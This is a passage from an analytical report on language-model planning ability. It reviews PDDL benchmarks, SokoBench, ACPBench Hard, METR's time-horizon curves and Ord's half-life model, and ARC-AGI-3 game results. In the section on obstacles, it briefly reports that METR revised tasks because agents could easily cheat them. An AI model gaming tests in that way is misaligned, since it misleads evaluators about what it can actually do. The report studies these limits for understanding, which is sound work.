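| Spanner: gather spanners, tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |

OpenAI's models improved abruptly. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with disguised names, and GPT-5 came out four months later. Many of the newer models' valid plans were long. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a 1,729-step plan for an elevator task. The general claim that language models can't plan is no longer tenable.

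Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of eleven tasks over the planners is small, given that each model has one attempt. Chance clearly plays some part, since the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more Blocksworld tasks with disguised names (39) than with ordinary ones (35). No planner is strong on every kind of task, and running all three and keeping whichever plan worked would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The planners also need only one processor core and solve many of these tasks in seconds, while the models need clusters of specialised chips.

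Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised disguised domains from their structure alone. For example, it worked out that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so memories of similar tasks may have helped it there. They never saw it identify Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Yet the disguise lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the first four domains and from 141 to 134 on the other four. If recognition explained the strong disguised score, the the second drop should have been much larger. However, as Bohnet and colleagues point out, Google's public interface returns a summary of the model's thinking, so the researchers may have missed some cases of recognition.

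### Where the models still trail

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 Rovers tasks, while LAMA solved 34, and it solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. It also trailed in Miconic and, when the tasks used ordinary names, slightly in Transport. Rovers stands out as hard for the models in particular, whereas in Sokoban even the best planner failed on more than half of the tasks.

Plan length may explain some of the differences in performance between domains, but it doesn't explain all of them. LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps in Miconic, 1,194 in Rovers and 860 in Sokoban, but only 21 in Spanner, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat every planner in Blocksworld, where LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 steps, the same as in Rovers.

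Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models excel where the same pattern of actions repeats, which fits the table better. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes eight actions instead of six on the four-block task above, but it requires no foresight, because it never puts a block on top of one that the plan still needs to move. A similar routine works in Spanner, where the agent walks a one-way path and can't return for a spanner it has left behind. The agent simply picks up every spanner it passes.

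Rovers and Sokoban have no such safe routine. In Rovers, several vehicles with different equipment and routes share the work, and a rover with a full store can't take another sample until it has emptied it. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in a passage may block the route to another. In both, a choice about one object can remove a precondition for handling another much later, and which choices do this varies from task to task. This looks like the structure of the firewall example. But this explanation is only inferred from success counts, and it wouldn't explain the failures in Miconic, where delivering passengers one by one always works. Those may simply be slips in a very long list, since a task can have up to 470 passengers.

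Bohnet and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that recipes matter. They gave Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) large Blocksworld tasks in which it had to extract blocks from separate towers and stack them. In one version, each tower held one wanted block, so the model could clear the towers one after another. In the other, each tower held two, so the order of work inside a tower mattered. The model solved about 58% of tasks in both versions, but the share it solved with a shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans in the second version were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Losing the neat decomposition made the model's plans less efficient but didn't lower its success rate, perhaps because it can always recover from a bad move in Blocksworld, which is often impossible in Sokoban.

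(Bohnet and colleagues also describe the model as tracking the optimum almost perfectly, which is hard to square with their 21%. Their comparison with planners is less informative than that of Corrêa and colleagues, because they stopped the planners after 60 seconds.)

### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly everything that makes Sokoban difficult. Its maps are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each appears in four orientations. The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right moves.

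Accuracy declined once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models almost always failed on long corridors. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Monti and colleagues wrote that this suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". That interpretation is surprising because the puzzle requires no decisions. They themselves attribute most of the errors to the model miscounting the squares in the corridor and then writing too many or too few moves.

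A version of the test with tools helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, using a domain file that people had written and checked, and a conventional planner then found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly and still fell as corridors got longer, which suggests that planning was not the main bottleneck. Syntax errors caused only seven failures in 320 runs. In most other failures, the planner correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length because the model had described it incorrectly. The model had more trouble with vertical corridors, which spread over many lines of text, than with horizontal ones, although the plan is equally simple in both.

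The abstract of the published version instead attributes the decline to errors that accumulate as the model writes its answer and that it can't recover from. This explanation is easier to defend and fits the other results, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans many times longer than 25 steps when the objects had names and the model didn't have to count rows of identical characters. The better-known dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle raises a similar question about what a long answer measures.

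### Questions about single steps

A model that fails to produce a plan may have gone wrong in many places, so *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight kinds of question, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and which step of a faulty plan fails first. The test has 1,040 questions from 13 domains, and the model has to write its own answer rather than choose from a list. Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly from 2024, and most of the scores were below 65%. o1-preview was the best at listing the possible actions, but it got only 44% of those questions right.

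This seems to contradict the long valid plans, because a model that can't tell which actions are possible should not get through 200 steps. Strict marking may explain part of the difference. The question asks for the complete list, and one missing or extra action makes the answer wrong. A model that judged each of nine actions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect list only 39% of the time. A plan needs just one suitable action at each step. However, partial credit raised o1-preview's score only to 57%, so strict marking is not the whole explanation.

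Token limits also held some models back. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for OpenAI's GPT OSS models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 60,000 on one of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks. The limit may well explain why DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 5% on listing possible actions, while DeepSeek V3, the ordinary model it was built from, scored 21%.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer open-weight models. The table compares o1-preview with Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model that they allowed to reason before answering.

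| Question | o1-preview (2024) | Qwen3.5-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | 44% | 39% |
| List everything an action would change | 89% | 76% |
| Find the first step of a plan that fails | 26% | 93% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 66% | 57% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 12% | 7% |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must bring about | 56% | 54% |

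The large gain on finding the faulty step is partly misleading. When o1-preview answered that question wrongly, it was off by exactly one step 86% of the time. Counting its correct answers, it came within one step in about nine cases out of ten. It may have struggled more with numbering steps than with recognising a broken precondition. Other errors look more like oversights. When listing an action's effects, o1-preview sometimes missed facts that the action makes false, though less often than it missed facts that the action makes true. For example, taking a picture leaves a rover's camera uncalibrated. A plan that overlooks this and takes a second picture without recalibrating the camera would fail.

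Huang and colleagues argue that the questions draw on two abilities. The first, judging single actions and their effects, improves with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, surveying everything that could or couldn't happen later, hardly improves, and the last three questions in the table require it. An agent about to close port 22 needs a little of the second ability to see that "updates installed" will become unreachable, but it doesn't need to survey every possible future, which is close to what the test requires.

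Their follow-up experiments suggest that, as with the corridors, much of the difficulty lay in describing the problem correctly. Giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable states raised its score on unreachable facts from 57% to 70%. Asking it to write a program to compute the list lowered the score to 35%, mostly because it mistranslated the task into code. Across all the questions, whenever its program computed the right list, the final answer was also right. Huang and colleagues tested models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters, but not GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for the strongest models.

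### Acting without checking

In all of these tests, the model receives the full description at the start. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with one in which an agent has to act. They wrote 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible, and kept a hidden PDDL version for checking. In the offline condition, the model read the description and returned a complete plan. In the online condition, an agent could either take an action or request the description, the rules for each action, or the current state. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt.

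The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline and 40% online. Working online should not have been harder, since an agent could request the description, write the same plan and carry it out step by step. The budget left enough calls to inspect the state before every action of a shortest plan, but the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

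Many of these failures are probably planning oversights by this report's definition, because a single request would have revealed the missing precondition. The same models did much better when they already had the information, so the failures don't show an inability to plan. It's uncertain how far the finding extends to current agents, because the four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, and success varied more between models than between prompting methods and agent designs.

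The models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks and proposed plans that could not succeed for the rest, although they almost never declared a solvable task impossible. In 2024, o1-preview did somewhat better, recognising 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks. Corrêa and colleagues' success counts don't measure this ability, because they include only tasks for which a model found a plan.

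### Every precondition is written down

Formal puzzles are useful evidence about oversights because, when the model has the whole description, missing information can't explain a failure. But success is more limited evidence, because the domain file states every precondition and effect, including the harmful ones, and leaves out nearly everything irrelevant. To write the firewall job in PDDL, for example, someone would have to specify that switching the firewall on ends the connection unless a rule allows port 22. A model that added the rule first would be respecting a dependency that the file's author had already identified.

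On the real server, nothing indicates that the port number or the firewall's default setting matters when installing updates. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 disguised tasks, which is good evidence that it can follow written rules through long plans. Those tasks don't test whether it would think to check what its connection depends on.

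## How success falls as tasks get longer

Models failed SokoBench's long corridors mostly by miscounting. Slips like that could lower success on any long task, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly.

### Small slips, multiplied

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error makes the task fail. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then *p* to the power *n*.

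| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

On a single step, the first two agents look almost equally good. Over 100 steps, one usually fails and the other usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the horizon in steps, *H*, at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

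*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

The last column of the table uses *s* = 0.5. Cutting the slip rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long, so an improvement that is barely visible on a short test can make a large difference on a long one.

The formula gives the same curve whether the failed steps are typing errors, forgotten facts or planning oversights such as missed dependencies, so we can infer little about the cause from a good fit. Departures from the curve are more informative. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it will perform like one that gets 99.9% right. If one error makes the next more likely, success will fall faster than the formula predicts.

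### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha and colleagues tested for such departures on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If the total was 12 and the next word was worth −40, the right answer was −28. They supplied both the plan, as the sequence of words, and the knowledge, as the dictionary, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

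Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, was almost perfect on the first turn when it answered without written reasoning. Within 15 turns, it had made at least one error in more than half of its attempts. At a steady 99% per turn, 86% of the attempts would still have been free of errors. Its slips must therefore have become more frequent, and the turn-by-turn scores confirm this. (Sinha and colleagues marked each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake didn't count twice.)

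The likely explanations were that the growing record was itself distracting or that the model was reacting to the mistakes in it. To test these, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Both explanations were right. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

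Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations of a text, because a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. They also report the effect in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld, the household simulation. For an agent on a server, a series of failed commands would make the next command more likely to be wrong, even when the plan is sound and the agent can still see every fact it needs.

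Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, however, were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when none were. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than the likely one. Or they may have approached each turn afresh because the set-up removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped the models that did not reason, but telling models to check their own answers only partly worked.

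In a further test, the researchers gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words when it had to answer directly. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would be about one error in 9,750 steps. All four reasoning models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

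The test is a limited model of agent work because the model never has to choose an action, and it may find shortcuts since numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on the test is necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient. Still, the test shows that success can fall steeply as tasks get longer, even when no planning is required.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

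Three months earlier, researchers at Apple had reached a much gloomier conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025). They compared models with and without extended reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1 and V3 or the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle that they made harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travellers. The models without extended reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, while reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limitation that reasoning only postpones.

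Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the smaller *N* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top. Each added disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, which is 2 to the power *N*, minus 1. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

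On such a scale, a small constant error rate per move looks like a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles. With ten disks, it would succeed about once in 30,000 attempts. Sinha and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, arguing that the models must have known the right procedure because they followed it for many moves before going wrong.

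*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises other objections. Listing every move for a tall tower takes a great deal of text, and a model that stops early because it is running out of room gets the same mark as one that can't work out the next move. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test whether the model can give the method without making it list every move. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under a rule about who may be together, were also impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the grading still counted the models' answers as failures.

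The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller river crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, yet it failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. If the model made independent slips at the same rate on every move, it would have done better on the shorter puzzle. The crossing may have required more foresight, since someone has to row back after each trip and the choice affects who can cross next. It may also have been less familiar, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet. The reply is surely right that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, but this counts against the slip explanation as well as Apple's.

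The limitation claimed in the Apple paper soon stopped being true of language models in general. Only months later, GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step elevator plan in tests, far longer than a ten-disk tower requires.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Agents' real tasks have no fixed number of moves, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful human times for each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that these typically come from about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timing and relies on estimates. Long tasks are the most affected, with human timings for only 5 of the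 31 that METR expected to take eight hours or more.

An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, multiply *h* by ¼ to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.6 it is about a tenth.

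On the January suite, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May 2026, METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on the same day that it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

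On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its own agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at only 46% in October.

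The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed an explanation for the shape of METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, so the risk of failure compounds as tasks get longer. Radioactive decay has the same constant hazard, and the 50% horizon becomes the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day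 task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Under this model, an agent's 50% horizon determines its horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model in the METR results that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

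The prediction fits later models much less well. The table compares it with METR's values. Those for GPT-5 come from METR's report on that model, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR measured the first three models on its original suite and Claude Opus 4.6 on the newer one. The 80% value for Opus 4.6 follows from the percentage changes in a March 2026 research note by METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Ratio of METR's two horizons |
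|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant hazard, it would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks and complete 10% of 16-hour tasks. On METR's curve, it fails 20% of the 27-minute tasks and completes about 33% of the 16-hour ones. The curve is therefore flatter than a constant hazard implies, with the agent doing worse than expected on short tasks and better than expected on long ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 13 hours, but a ratio between the two horizons like that of Opus 4.6 would put it at about 4 hours.

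In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate. Ord accepted a reanalysis that let the failure rate change with task length and found that it declined for every model. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose estimated rate of decline was about the same as other models' despite the unusual gap between its horizons.

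### Why the curve might be flat

Part of the flatness comes from how METR fits its curve. The curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few such failures flatten all of it. METR tested this in a March note by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. The change added successes to the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

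Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because some tasks labelled as short are really long and some labelled as long are really short. METR thinks most individual timings are within a factor of three of the true value, and most estimates within a factor of four. With a rough correction for this noise, the two horizons of Opus 4.6 are 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. Their ratio is 0.17, about half of what a constant hazard would give, so the noise seems to explain only part of the flatness.

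The 80% horizons are also less precise than they look. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If a model succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, a tiny change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 5. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 25 and 27 minutes, are just inside the top of this range.

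The more interesting explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In an invented example, half of all tasks are routine for an agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and the other half are awkward, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task. Across both kinds, the agent's 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, compared with the 62 minutes that a single constant hazard would predict. The curve is flatter even though the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works, because the awkward tasks cause failures even at short lengths, while most of the remaining successes at long lengths come from the routine ones.

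Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that fitting better curves can't rule it out. Whenever β is 1 or less, as it is for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise as the work goes on. The declining hazard that persuaded Ord may therefore result from the mixture.

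Repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome, which the curve doesn't show. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. Across all of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts at a task were independent.

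Zhao uses this agreement to test whether each task's hazard is constant. If it is, the chance of succeeding twice on a four-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on an eight-hour task of the same kind. The curve for two successes should then match the curve for one, shifted by exactly one doubling of length. For five of the strongest models in METR's original data, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the shift was smaller than that. This suggests that failure becomes more likely per minute as tasks lengthen, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But in the newer data, when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the result held for none of the ten strongest models.

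Even a firm result could be explained in two ways. Errors might compound within a task, as they did for the models without reasoning that Sinha and colleagues tested, or long tasks might be harder per minute than short ones. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't show which explanation is right. Lengthening one task in stages would help distinguish them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* takes a step in that direction with length curves that measure a task by the number of actions it requires.

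### Obstacles and oversights

A model that fails the same task six times out of six has probably met an obstacle, something in the task that it can't get past or reliably gets wrong. That obstacle could be a planning oversight. An agent that never works out that it needs SSH would close port 22 on every attempt, whereas an agent that occasionally mistypes the port number would usually succeed. But a model could also fail every time because the task needs an obscure file format, a tool that the harness lacks, or a guess about what an ambiguous instruction meant. Some obstacles are flaws in the test itself. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat.

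The flat curve thus suggests that independent slips at a uniform rate don't explain most failures, and it leaves planning as one candidate among several. It is also evidence against a fixed limit on the length of task a model can reason ahead through. Such a limit would make the curve steep, with success nearly certain on shorter tasks and nearly impossible on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fails a fifth of the half-hour tasks and, if METR's curve holds that far out, completes a third of the 16-hour ones. Models might still have a limit on how far apart a fact and its use can be. Human time doesn't measure that distance, because a 16-hour task can consist of many short stretches that hardly depend on one another.

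METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and have a clear standard of success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. The November update included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These are failures of judgement, and they don't have to involve planning, since a designer can foresee every step of running a test that measures something nobody needs to know.

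A different gap in the suite matters more for planning oversights. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. An agent that breaks something can usually repair it and still pass. That isn't possible in the firewall job, so an agent could have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and still be prone to locking itself out of a server.

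## Simulated games and businesses

In a formal puzzle, the agent can read every rule before it starts, and in most of METR's tasks it can fix its mistakes. In a simulated world, it may have to discover the rules by acting, wait weeks of simulated time to learn whether a decision was good, and work within a budget that its mistakes can exhaust. An agent on an unfamiliar server faces much the same difficulties. But failures in simulated worlds are harder to interpret, because an agent that breaks a rule it couldn't have known hasn't overlooked anything.

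### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, released in March 2026. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells on each turn and takes one action. Depending on the game, the player may press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

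The scoring rewards economy as well as success. For each level it completes, a model earns

(human number of actions / model's number of actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. Suppose people need ten actions for each level, and a model finishes the first in ten and the second in twenty, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) / 15, or 10%.

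The human figures come from 486 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game. A typical person might not finish them all.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games that ARC Prize uses for testing, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from spring 2026, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. If all 55 of those games had five levels, a model could score 0.43% by completing the first level at the human pace in three or four games and completing no levels in the others.

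### What went wrong in 160 runs

Scores this low make it hard to tell why the models did badly, so for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's staff went through 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. They wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The standard test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so they analysed separate runs in which the model had to describe what it was thinking.

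They found three common failures. In the most common one, the model learned what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

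The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout. It wasted its actions testing moves that would make sense only in Breakout, and also scored 0%.

A model could also win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them into place, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

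The cd82 failure is the closest of these to a planning oversight, because the model had already seen both actions it needed and the target was on the screen. In ls20 and ka59, the plan may have followed sensibly from a false theory of the game. That would make the failure a mistake in James Reason's sense, but an oversight only if the model had good reason to doubt the theory. Opus 4.7 arguably had reason to in ka59, once its clicks stopped working.

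The two models also tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In one game, it correctly noticed that two objects mirrored each other's movements, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### From 0.43% to 99.9%

These failures did not last long. The table shows scores under ARC Prize's standard conditions, in which the model has no special tools and carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies.

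| Model | Date of result (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Some of the early progress came from treating the games as systems of objects instead of pictures, a change that ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

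ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much higher score, 99.9%, for Astra in a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning between turns. In a run with that harness at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This comparison is demanding because the human median for each level covers only the people who completed it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the same kind of harness by December.

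A model that scores 99.9% can't often be failing in any of the three ways. ARC Prize had accurately described these failures as common to the leading models of the spring, but they would have been a poor basis for a claim about language models in general. Both developers' models shared them, as the first test of a characteristic oversight requires, but they failed the test of survival within about half a year.

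The developers may have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions targeted training as a plausible cause and notes narrower gains on independent tests. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier tests. It tried to prevent a repeat by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones, though a model could still get better at puzzle games in general. If training explains the gains, they may not carry over to an unfamiliar server. But the failures would still have been gaps in what the models had learned, not a limit built into the way they generate text.

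### The same model with its reasoning kept

The standard harness discards all of Astra's reasoning except what Astra writes down for its next turn. ARC Prize's "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the reasoning, in a form that only OpenAI can read, and compacts the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
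|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap between the columns measures the effect of preserved state and context management, since the model and the games are the same. The gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and more than 61 with no extended reasoning, where Astra still scores 96.7% if the harness preserves its state. Effort makes a large difference only in the left-hand column. One explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again on every turn, so it benefits from more time to do so. However, ARC Prize changed two things at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from the preserved reasoning and how much from compaction.

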